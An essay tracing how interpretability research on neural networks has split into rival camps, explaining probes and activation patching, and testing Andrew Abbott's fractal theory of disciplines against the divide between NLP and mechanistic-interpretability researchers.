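# Recursive Splits within Interpretability Research

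## What do interpretability researchers study, and where have they divided?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Language models and most systems that classify photographs are neural networks, which are programs whose abilities come from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules that programmers write. The field is young but has already divided more than once. Researchers have disagreed over whether to start from a network's small parts or from whole concepts, and later over whether to aim for full understanding or for partial understanding that is useful now.

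### Inside a trained network

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" has to supply the next word. It first turns each word into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. After the last layer, the model scores every word in its vocabulary, and if training went well, "Paris" scores highest.

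The arithmetic within a layer is simple. In the image network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the neurons in the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero. Leaving out a constant term, this is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ),

where the x's are the outputs of earlier neurons and the w's are the weights. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −1, which becomes 0. The neuron therefore responds when its first input is strong and its second is weak. Language models also contain attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. They allow something about "France" to reach the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction.

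A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, so they change when the input changes, for example when "Italy" replaces "France" in a sentence.

An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. The model guesses the next word in a vast quantity of text, and after each batch of guesses the procedure adjusts the weights so that the right words score a little higher. As the 29-author review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers design only this process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The code that runs the finished model doesn't explain those mechanisms, because it specifies how to multiply and add and would be the same for a model that answered "Lyon". The difference between the two models lies in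 the weights, which can number in the billions and have no labels.

The output also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which a network got the right answer in an unexpected way. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The model that answers "Paris" might have looked up a fact about France or finished a phrase that was common in its training text, and the answer would be the same either way.

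### Watching a network and changing it

A researcher with access to a model can see and alter every one of its weights and activations, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts interpretability methods into two groups. Observation-based methods examine the network's weights and activations without changing the network. Intervention-based methods change something in the network or its input and record what happens.

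The simplest kind of observation is to run many sentences through the model and note which ones activate a given component most. Researchers may then label the component by what those sentences share, such as "France" for a neuron that responds to "The capital of France is" and other sentences about France, but these labels are fragile. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same pattern of activations very different meanings depending on which data set the example sentences came from.

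A researcher can make the observation more systematic with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For the running example, the researcher gathers sentences about France and Italy, labels each with its country, and records the activations of one layer as the model processes them. The probe learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted values, and classifies a sentence as "France" when the total passes a threshold. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not in its training data.

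Suppose the probe is right 99 times in 100. The layer then holds information that separates France from Italy, but the model may not use this information to produce "Paris". The word "France" was in the prompt, and a trace of it could survive in many layers even if no later layer uses it. The probe may also have learned an accidental pattern in the data. If the French sentences happened to be longer, a probe for sentence length would do just as well, and a probe with thousands of activations to choose from can find many such patterns. This was a problem in early probing work on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that, in poorly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

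An intervention can test what the probe leaves open. The standard method is activation patching, which Sharkey and colleagues illustrate with the same two countries. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of France is", overwrites one component's activations with the saved Italian ones partway through, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If the model now ranks "Rome" above "Paris", the overwritten activations carried information that the model uses to choose between the two capitals. If the answer is still "Paris", either the component made no difference here or other parts of the network supplied the same information. By repeating the procedure for each component, the researcher can map where the model makes the choice.

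This is stronger evidence than the probe's because the researcher has changed one thing and watched the output change. But patching can identify only what differs between the two prompts. Both have a city as their answer, so this experiment cannot locate what makes the model name a city at all. Changing activations can also put a model into states that never arose in training, where it may behave oddly. Still, it is fairly settled that interventions give stronger evidence than probes, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then test. They allow that a correlation may be good enough where it continues to hold on new data. That might be enough for someone who only wants to be warned of a problem.

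### Features and circuits

Two terms recur in almost everything that follows. The first is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents. Olah and colleagues proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. A layer with a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. The strength of the feature is how far the point lies along the direction, computed by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. "This sentence concerns France" could be one such direction, and the weights of the France probe are an attempt to find it. A direction can also correspond to a single neuron, if every other neuron has a weight of zero. Single neurons often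 make poor units of analysis, however. Olah and colleagues found one in their image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A circuit is a small part of a network whose connected components together carry out one identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues define its nodes as features and its edges as the weights that join them. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its weights connect it to earlier features for windows and wheels, and they excite it when the windows are at the top of its field of view and the wheels at the bottom. A circuit for the sentence about France would presumably include attention heads that bring the country's name to the final position and later components that turn "capital" and "France" into a high score for "Paris". Researchers have developed ways of tracing such circuits. They have also developed sparse autoencoders,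 which are small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

### The divisions in order of date

The first division arose in 2020, in research on images. At the time, researchers mostly explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Doubts about these maps were growing. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which some saliency methods gave explanations that depended on neither the model nor the process that had generated the data. On 10 March 2020, Olah and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles on circuits. Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for this work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he has confirmed he meant it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. In its narrow sense, the name covers explanations through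 the causal mechanisms inside a network, so the patching experiment above would qualify but the probe alone would not. Many people now use it for any study of a model's internals, or for the work of a particular community.

That community turned to language models in 2021, after several of the circuits researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic. Researchers in natural language processing had already been analysing how neural networks handle grammar since at least 2016, using probes among other tools. For some years, the two groups worked largely separately on similar problems.

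In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave a rival programme its name. The paper called its own approach "top-down" and classed mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. Bottom-up work starts from neurons, weights or circuits and builds towards an account of behaviour. Top-down work starts from a high-level concept, such as honesty, and looks for how the whole network represents it. Given the sentence about France, a bottom-up researcher would pick out components and ask what each contributes to "Paris", while a top-down researcher might start with the concept of truth and ask how the model's activations differ between true and false statements about capitals. Zou and colleagues wanted to control such representations as well as read them, for instance by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does.

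Sharkey and colleagues covered both approaches in their January 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. They described one as finding the roles of given components and the other as finding the components for given roles.

The next division concerned how much understanding to aim for. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals for future ones. Within days Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), as a personal opinion. Gao wrote that the goal of the ambitious programme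 is "to fully understand how neural networks work". By 18 December, the post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) was using "pragmatic" and "ambitious" as names for two sides in a current debate. That year's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a survey of the field, gave each side its own entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Reverse engineering*, and listed Lee Sharkey as a researcher in both.

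A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, also took a more pragmatic approach. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One can read this sequence as a single opposition returning under new names, or as researchers parting ways because some methods worked and others did not. The 2025 dispute resembles a complaint Olah and colleagues made in 2020, that interpretability research tended to judge a method by its usefulness rather than by whether it yielded true statements about networks. The sociologist Andrew Abbott has described academic fields in which the same opposition keeps returning in this way within each of the sides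 it created. But the people involved also changed their minds. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai all signed the pragmatic statement less than a year after putting their names to the review of open problems, and they and their co-authors gave disappointing progress as one of their reasons.

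## What did Andrew Abbott claim about how disciplines split?

Andrew Abbott, of the University of Chicago, claimed that the social sciences keep dividing along the same few oppositions. He set out the theory in *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), disputing the common belief that the social sciences make steady progress. *Después de Chaos. Auto similaridad en las ciencias sociales* (Abbott, 2016) summarises and extends the book's argument. Abbott wrote the essay in English as "After Chaos", but his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists only German and Spanish versions in print.

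Abbott wanted to make sense of a long quarrel between positivists and interpretivists. Positivists think researchers can and should measure social life formally. Interpretivists think this is impossible, and that researchers should work out what social life means to the people in it. Abbott thought the two sides were talking past each other, because work that one sociologist called positivist struck another as interpretive.

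### The same opposition at every level

A fractal is a shape that looks the same however closely one examines it. In *Methods of Discovery*, Abbott (2004) gives the example of the woodland fern, whose fronds are little ferns made up of still smaller ferns. A mathematical example is the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. Someone without a ruler can't tell the whole set from a tiny part of it.

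A fractal distinction is an opposition between two sides that reappears inside each side. Abbott's simplest case is the division of social science into quantitative and qualitative research. Each half contains a more quantitative and a more qualitative kind of work, which gives four cells:

| | More quantitative version | More qualitative version |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantitative research** | Linear causal models, which estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome | Clustering and scaling, which use numbers to describe which cases resemble each other |
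| **Qualitative research** | Indexing and coding of cultural material, a formal measurement of culture | Purely interpretive ethnography |

The positivists and interpretivists each divide in the same way. Positivist sociologists like to run surveys, and interpretivists like to do ethnography, which means living among the people one studies. Some survey researchers worry about how respondents understand each question, while others trust that misunderstandings will amount to random error. Some ethnographers index their field notes and look for patterns, while others study how a person used a particular word in a particular sentence. Abbott remarks that the survey researchers who treat misunderstandings as random error have more in common, in some ways, with the ethnographers who index their notes than with the other survey researchers.

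A fractal distinction differs from a hierarchy because it uses the same principle at every level. A library, by contrast, might divide its books by language, then by subject, then by author.

The four cells also don't lie along a single scale from most quantitative to most qualitative, as Abbott shows with history and sociology. Historians originally explained particular events by telling what happened, and sociologists looked for causes and general rules. Then some historians began to apply causal methods, and somewhat later some sociologists began to explain typical patterns of events through narrative. In their methods, these historians ended up closer to quantitative social scientists than to most historians, and these sociologists closer to historians than to most sociologists. A single scale would show the two groups passing each other, but not that the historians still counted as historians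 and the sociologists as sociologists. A researcher's position therefore depends on both choices and on their order.

### Labels that depend on the opponent

Abbott calls labels such as "positivist" indexical because their meaning depends on the opponent, much as the meaning of "here" depends on the speaker. A listener learns little from a sociologist's claim to be a positivist without knowing who the other sociologists in the conversation are. Abbott compares this to kinship. Two people can work out how they are related by finding their nearest common ancestor, and two social scientists can place each other by finding the point at which their approaches diverged. This saves a lot of effort in a field with too many approaches for anyone to learn them all, but it also causes frequent misunderstanding because the meanings of the labels shift.

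Scholars can also use it against opponents. A scholar who wants to absorb an opponent can trace both positions back to a shared ancestor and present the opponent's as a variant of the scholar's own, while one who wants a fight can ignore everyone else and dwell on the small differences between close relatives. *Die Vielfalt soziologischen Erklärens und die (Un-)Vermeidbarkeit des Eklektizismus* (Adloff and Büttner, 2013) describes a German case of the first tactic. The sociologist Hartmut Esser and a colleague had stopped calling themselves rational-choice theorists, who explain social life through individuals choosing what suits them best, and presented their model as a union of sociology's three main paradigms. Karl-Dieter Opp, who was still a rational-choice theorist, replied that the model was an extension of a broad theory of rational action. Interpretive sociologists also went on counting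 Esser as a rational-choice theorist, because they thought he had not moved far enough from that position.

Indexicality makes the theory harder to test, because if "positivist" can mean something different at each level, an observer who wants to find the same opposition everywhere can usually stretch the word to find it.

### How a split unfolds

In Abbott's account of change, a field splits into two sides, A and B, which come into conflict, and B loses. A then takes over B's questions and methods, often under new names. Abbott calls this remapping. Some members of A now work on B's old concerns, so A contains an A-like group and a B-like group, though both still think of themselves as A. These two groups may come into conflict in the next round. If the B-like group wins, as often happens when a field is trying to hold the centre ground, it has to take over the A-like group's concerns.

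His main example comes from American sociology. Consensus theorists held that shared norms keep a society stable, while conflict theorists saw social life as a struggle between groups. During this dispute, the conflict theorists found it easy to attack the concept of an institution, which seemed to express an unthinking belief in stability. They won in the 1970s, which brought them into a wider dispute with economists, who regarded institutions and other collective things as an illusion produced by individuals acting in markets. To answer the economists, the conflict theorists had to explain why so much of social life is stable, as the consensus theorists had done before them. In this wider dispute, sociology as a whole now looked like the consensus side.

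In a passage of *Chaos of Disciplines* that Adloff and Büttner quote, Abbott wrote, "A generation triumphs over its elders, then calmly resurrects their ideas". Remapping can let this happen unnoticed, because once an idea has a new name, younger scholars can't easily find the old version, so they rediscover it. Abbott mentions the many titles that promise to bring something "back in". He allows that the idea usually changes a little when it returns. For example, what Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called "symbolic universes", in the language of phenomenological philosophy, came back as "discourse" among followers of Michel Foucault, who drew on literary theory.

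Abbott summarises the conflict-theory case in a few sentences and gives the references only in the book, so the summary alone illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it. The book's longer case studies cover stress research, history and sociology, and social constructionism, the view that people create social reality as they go along. Abbott chose these cases himself, so they show that the pattern can occur, but not how often a defeated position disappears.

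Two of his cases also show what can set off a new round of splitting. From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers on stress looked for correlations between unusual events in people's lives and their later distress. When the correlations proved weak, the researchers added "coping", a story about what happens between the event and the distress. Measures of coping also proved weak, and the researchers turned to questions of interpretation, such as when heavy drinking stops being a way to cope and becomes a symptom.

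The second case is criminology, which most sociologists regarded as a field of hard facts. Chicago's recorded crime rate rose by 83 percent in 1962, and everyone knew that this was because the police had changed their reporting procedures, not because crime had jumped. Some criminologists responded that researchers should survey victims instead of counting arrests. To design the surveys, these realists had to answer the kinds of questions that constructionists liked to ask, such as whether a series of harassing acts was one event or many.

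In both cases researchers moved because a method had failed, and they moved to a position already available in the old opposition. Abbott suggests that the great debates may have begun as tricks for getting unstuck and only later became principles that organise whole disciplines, though he says he isn't sure the argument holds. A failed method would therefore count as evidence against his theory only if it led researchers to a position outside the old opposition.

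### Growing fields, shrinking fields and careers

Most fields subdivide as they grow, but Abbott does not regard every subdivision as fractal. He calls the ordinary kind differentiation and uses biology as his example. Biology divided into evolution, ecology, genetics, microbiology and other specialties, and these divided again into areas such as molecular genetics. All of them are still biology in some sense, but the original division does not recur within each one.

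Abbott links the difference to resources. When a field is gaining money and posts, it can keep subdividing almost indefinitely, since each new approach can have its own specialty. He considers fractal cycles more likely when those resources are scarce. In an academic world that has stopped expanding, advancement is harder and the rewards for novelty, real or imagined, are higher. A young scholar then has more to gain from overturning the dominant approach than from adding to it.

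Abbott has since complicated this account. His 2014 article "The Problem of Excess" bases a social theory on the premise that the central human problem is dealing with excess rather than scarcity. In "After Chaos" he applies this idea to scholarship, where there are too many things to know and too many ways to know them, and disciplines give their members a manageable amount to read in common. This is compatible with the scarcity condition, because a field can have too many ideas and too few jobs, but anyone who applies that condition has to say what is scarce.

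Careers also set the pace of the cycle. In one full turn, which Abbott calls a generational paradigm, a group splits from the orthodoxy, the two sides fight, and the winner absorbs the loser's concerns. The founders write unconventional and interesting work. The next generation consolidates the approach in systematic treatises and trains the first graduate students. The early work uses up the facts that fit the paradigm best. Later recruits either apply the paradigm mechanically to new material or, if bolder, push it into areas where it fits badly and add variables and qualifications to make it work. Either way, the approach loses its original clarity, and ambitious young scholars move to the opposite side.

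Abbott wrote in *Chaos of Disciplines* that the cycle "indelibly marks careers that begin in its different phases" (quoted in the course-blog discussion *Locating The Deep Structure of Social Scientific Inquiry?*). On this account, scholars who trained during the fight should hold different assumptions from those who trained after it. Abbott doesn't treat the timing as exact. Feminism, for instance, has lasted more than one generation as an academic paradigm.

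A paradigm can end in the blurred middle, but sometimes its most committed members keep splitting at the extreme edge until only small sects remain. Abbott calls this fractionation, and cites the vulgar, cultural and structural Marxists of American universities in the late twentieth century. Sociologists of science also split this way. By contrast, labelling theorists, who argued that a person becomes a criminal only through arrest, conviction and sentencing, eventually drifted back towards the middle.

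Abbott thinks universities can withstand this turmoil because their departments hardly change. An American sociology department is part of both its university and its discipline, and it offers jobs and a degree whatever its members currently believe. Ideas can therefore change quickly without threatening anyone's employer. Much of interpretability research is based in companies and doesn't have this protection.

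### Several oppositions at once

The debates Abbott lived through involved at least six oppositions: positivism versus interpretation, analysis versus narrative, realism versus constructionism, social structure versus culture, individuals versus groups, and general versus local knowledge. Most researchers treated these as a single choice. Someone who preferred formal measurement usually also preferred causal analysis, believed in hard social facts and sought general laws. The opposing camp usually took the other side on all six.

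Abbott pictures the six choices as steps in six different directions. If everyone who takes the positivist step also takes the analytic, realist and other matching steps, all researchers end up on a single line, and the six distinctions reduce to one. The rest of the space, made up of the other possible ways of studying society, stays empty. He therefore thinks researchers make the most interesting advances when they combine choices that don't usually go together.

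John Mohr, for example, took a positivist approach to a cultural subject, how nineteenth-century New Yorkers thought about the poor. He fed the official descriptions of clients from dozens of social service agencies into a computer, counted two types of needy people as close if they appeared in the same descriptions, and mapped the result. The usual approach would have been to read texts critically. Abbott credits Mohr with a picture of poverty that nobody had seen before. Interpretivists object that later work in this style treats words as if they were meanings, so that "culture" no longer refers to what interpretivists study.

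A split that looks like the return of an old opposition may therefore be about a different question that usually accompanies it. For example, two researchers can agree about measurement and still disagree about whether to seek general laws. An observer who treats these as a single question will mistake two separate disputes for one that keeps recurring.

### Can such a field accumulate knowledge?

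If the same disputes keep recurring, it isn't obvious in what sense a discipline learns anything. Abbott compares the methods of social science to rock, paper, scissors. Statistical analysis beats ethnography because it generalises, history beats statistical analysis by showing where the statistical categories came from, and ethnography beats history by showing how people reinterpret their own past. Each method wins only by its own standard, so there is no overall ranking. He concludes that criticism between methods gives researchers more to say about society without making them more right in any global sense. Adloff and Büttner sum up his position by calling change in the social sciences progressive but not cumulative.

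"After Chaos" gives a more detailed answer, in three layers. The bottom layer consists of recorded events such as births, deaths and financial transactions, which Abbott calls Rankean facts after the historian Leopold von Ranke. These accumulate easily. The top layer consists of very general starting points, such as the idea that social life is only the sum of what individuals do, or that all of it is conflict between groups. These don't accumulate, and none of them can decisively refute another. The middle layer consists of generational paradigms, in which researchers combine one of the starting points with a suitable body of facts and build on each other's results for a while. Then the paradigm dissolves in the way described above, and the next group begins from a different starting point.

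Abbott's evidence for this is that sociologists are again debating questions such as whether inequality is growing, using new methods and mostly rediscovered theories. Their predecessors' answers were lost or ignored rather than refuted.

He then draws a contrast with the natural sciences, where researchers fit facts into theories of middling scope and those theories into more general ones, so that even the most abstract level changes as knowledge grows. The philosopher William Whewell described science this way in the nineteenth century. Abbott qualifies this description by calling it the core of scientific ideology but not necessarily of most scientific practice, and by repeating Thomas Kuhn's point that a later theory may be more complete without covering all the facts that the earlier one did.

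It is unclear whether Abbott's theory applies to technical fields. He developed it for the social sciences, and his example of ordinary differentiation is a natural science. But he also thought self-similarity was important throughout social life, and engineers compete for jobs and attention as sociologists do. Whether the theory applies probably depends on whether a field's results can rule out one of its general starting points. In *Methods of Discovery*, Abbott describes a kind of explanation that succeeds when it lets people intervene, and gives the germ theory of disease as an example. This kind of explanation works best where there is a "narrow neck", a single necessary cause that people can act on, and he finds few of these in society. A field that could reliably find such causes would have a way to settle its arguments that sociology mostly lacks.

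### What would count for or against the theory

Abbott's theory is awkward to test because he also offered it as advice. In another line from the book that the course blog quotes, he called the fractal model "a recipe for making real change happen". His account does imply six things that an observer could look for in any field, although he did not set them out as a checklist.

1. The same principle should divide the field at each level. If the first split was over measurement, each half should later split over measurement too. Later splits over unrelated matters would count against the theory, and so would a half that subdivided by topic and never reopened the original question. The observer has to define the opposition before looking, and in words narrow enough that some splits would fail to match.

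2. The winning side should remap the losing side's concerns and then divide over them. It would count against the theory if those concerns disappeared, or if the losers carried on separately as a specialty of their own. Borrowing alone is weak evidence, since researchers in any field adopt techniques that work.

3. Old ideas should return under new names, with their advocates largely unaware of the earlier versions. The theory would do badly if the advocates cited their predecessors, explained what had changed since, and could now do something that the predecessors had tried and failed to do.

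4. Fractal cycles should be more common where resources are scarce, and ordinary differentiation where they are plentiful. A rapidly growing field that kept splitting over the same question would be a counterexample. It would not be a fatal one, because Abbott says only that scarcity makes the cycles more likely, and senior posts can be scarce even when money is not.

5. The splits should follow academic generations, with newcomers attacking an approach that their elders had consolidated. If established researchers changed sides in the middle of their careers, or if the whole cycle took a few years, then something other than generational turnover would have to explain the timing. A split that came soon after a particular experimental result would suggest that the result was the cause.

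6. The field should fail to accumulate knowledge across its splits. Each side may build on its own results for a time, since Abbott expects that, but the other side should ignore them, and the next dispute should begin roughly where the last one did. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a finding that both sides accepted and that forced one of them to give up its starting point.

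## Why did two communities study the same language models?

By 2021, two groups of researchers were studying the inner workings of language models with much the same tools, and for about two years they had little contact. One group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The other came from computer vision and AI safety and called its work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the two groups, that the groups differed mostly in culture. Both researchers come from the NLP side, and they presented the paper in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's interpretability workshop.

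### From images to language

Chris Olah has said that he coined the term to persuade sceptics of interpretability to give his own work a second look. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject.

Machine learning research then focused mostly on images. Saphra found that in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body in NLP.

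NLP researchers occasionally borrowed saliency maps but relied more on probes and other methods. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues found that a few specialised attention heads contributed most to a transformer's performance and that the rest could be removed. The same year, Anthony Bau and colleagues identified important neurons in translation models and used them to control the output. The community met at BlackboxNLP, which was first held in 2018 and was a popular ACL workshop from the start. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference.

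Circuit analysis was therefore new in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language in 2021, it was continuing work that NLP researchers had begun. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge one important advance. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained how induction heads work together. When a model has read "ABABA", these heads find an earlier "A" and predict the letter that followed it, "B". The finding excited NLP researchers too.

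### Four meanings of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, it means explaining a network through causal mechanisms in its intermediate layers. In the broad technical sense, it means any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. The same piece of work can count under one and not another:

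| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study of induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patching experiment published at BlackboxNLP in 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A safety researcher's list of which sentences activate each feature, with no intervention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An NLP researcher's probe for grammar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
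| An NLP researcher's study of a model's answers alone | No | No | No | Yes |

Some causality researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would fail this test because it doesn't show how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

In practice, researchers often used "mechanistic interpretability" in its cultural sense. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field described it as work that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, and gave no strict technical definition. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique, even though that paper had used patching to find out where to edit a model.

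### Old ideas under new names

That credit was also wrong. The paper, known as ROME, appeared in 2022, but two teams had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020. One of them, led by Jesse Vig, used it to study gender bias in language models. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher and a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-authored both Vig's paper and ROME, so the mistake mainly dated the NLP community's work two years too late rather than denying the community credit.

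Similar complaints came from within AI safety. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* is a forum post by a researcher who had helped write a large survey of interpretability. Of the survey's 21 subsections, only one was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four. The post's main example is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers had studied closely related problems since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on word representations had already used both "superposition" and "polysemous". Another example is contrast-consistent search, which trains a classifier on a model's activations without labelled answers. Its inventors called the classifier a probe but did not discuss the existing literature on probing.

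One reader of the post objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of its examples, and another argued that reframing old ideas can be valuable in itself. Some of the examples are stronger than others. Earlier papers used the same technique as patching, whereas "entanglement" and "superposition" are overlapping ideas, and the post acknowledges that Olah's group knew of the earlier work and discussed it much more thoroughly by 2022.

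NLP researchers made most of their complaints on social media. In 2023 Jacob Andreas wrote that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel said that many of the claims in another piece of mechanistic work were already in print. Belinkov criticised *Representation Engineering*, the paper by Zou and colleagues that named the top-down programme. He called the work important but said it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. The complaint about baselines is the most serious, since a method can look impressive only because nobody has compared it with the best existing one. Belinkov's criticism also shows that NLP researchers thought the top-down side neglected their work too, not just the bottom-up side.

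According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers were repeating old arguments as well as old findings. They name three:

- **Correlation against causation.** NLP researchers came to want interventions that confirmed what a probe had found. Researchers have since made the same demand of sparse autoencoders.
- **Simple features against complex subnetworks.** Critics of work on single neurons doubted that anyone could explain a large model as the sum of its parts.
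- **Expressive mappings against constrained ones.** A powerful probe can find almost anything in a network's activations, so researchers disagreed about how simple a probe should be.

The first argument is still going. In 2026 BlackboxNLP announced a reproducibility challenge with a warning that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analysis can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This was the old objection to probing, now applied to the methods of both communities. It suggests that the arguments keep coming back partly because nobody has solved the underlying problems, which newcomers would have faced even if they had read every NLP paper.

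### Recruits, venues and money

The two communities recruited in different ways. Many mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became one of their main routes into the field. The *EIS V* post reports that senior people often advised newcomers to start a project rather than spend much time on the literature. Some of them also used the mildly dismissive term "traditional interpretability" for all other interpretability research.

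The two communities also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in online chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know these forums existed, and mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their silence for lack of interest. ACL's restrictions on posting papers before review, which it had lifted by 2024, also put off mechanistic researchers.

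Money was another reason. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave out millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research, and student interest followed. When the NLP professor Sasha Rush asked people about to start a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely attribute the label's spread among their NLP colleagues to such incentives, including free pizza at student societies.

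This makes a good case that recruitment, venues and funding kept the groups apart, but a weaker one that their methods hardly differed. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by the lead authors' backgrounds and networks, which can't show whether the two groups worked differently. They also describe NLP researchers as making more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while mechanistic researchers concentrated on circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who belong to neither group, report that mechanistic researchers defended their work by arguing that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The work on induction heads supports that defence, because a group trying to reverse-engineer whole networks had a reason to ask how heads combine, which earlier studies of individual heads had not explained.

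### Citations and surveys

Most of the evidence for the clash comes from individual posts, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often the two communities cite each other. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) came closest with *From Insights to Actions*, which measured how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They built a network of 185,384 publications from every paper at the two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability.

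NLP researchers paid a good deal of attention to the interpretability work in their own field. The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most citations to such papers came from outside the specialty. Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered the research important. But most thought NLP would still have progressed without it, only more slowly, and respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than other respondents did. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other NLP topics, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

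The study cannot measure the divide, because its starting set left out BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's blog, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. The survey partly fills this gap, since some respondents named mechanistic papers and blog posts among the work that had influenced them. Mosbach and colleagues also count the "residual stream" among the metaphors that made interpretability papers influential. This is Anthropic's 2021 picture of each layer as reading from and writing to a shared channel. So at least some mechanistic ideas had reached NLP researchers by spring 2024, when the survey ran.

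The label "mechanistic interpretability" is probably common at the venues where people study language models and still rare in the wider literature on explaining AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for 2024 and found 23 publications that combined the term with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They concluded that academia had not broadly adopted the term, but noted that the database omits blogs and forums and that many researchers do related work without using the name. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the topic reached 100 papers at three venues in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold.

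### Since 2024

The NLP community has adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" in its own publications. In 2024, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues subtitled *The Quest for the Right Mediator* a survey of "causal interpretability". When the paper appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, the subtitle used "Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP" instead. Its authors include Belinkov and Anthropic's Samuel Marks.

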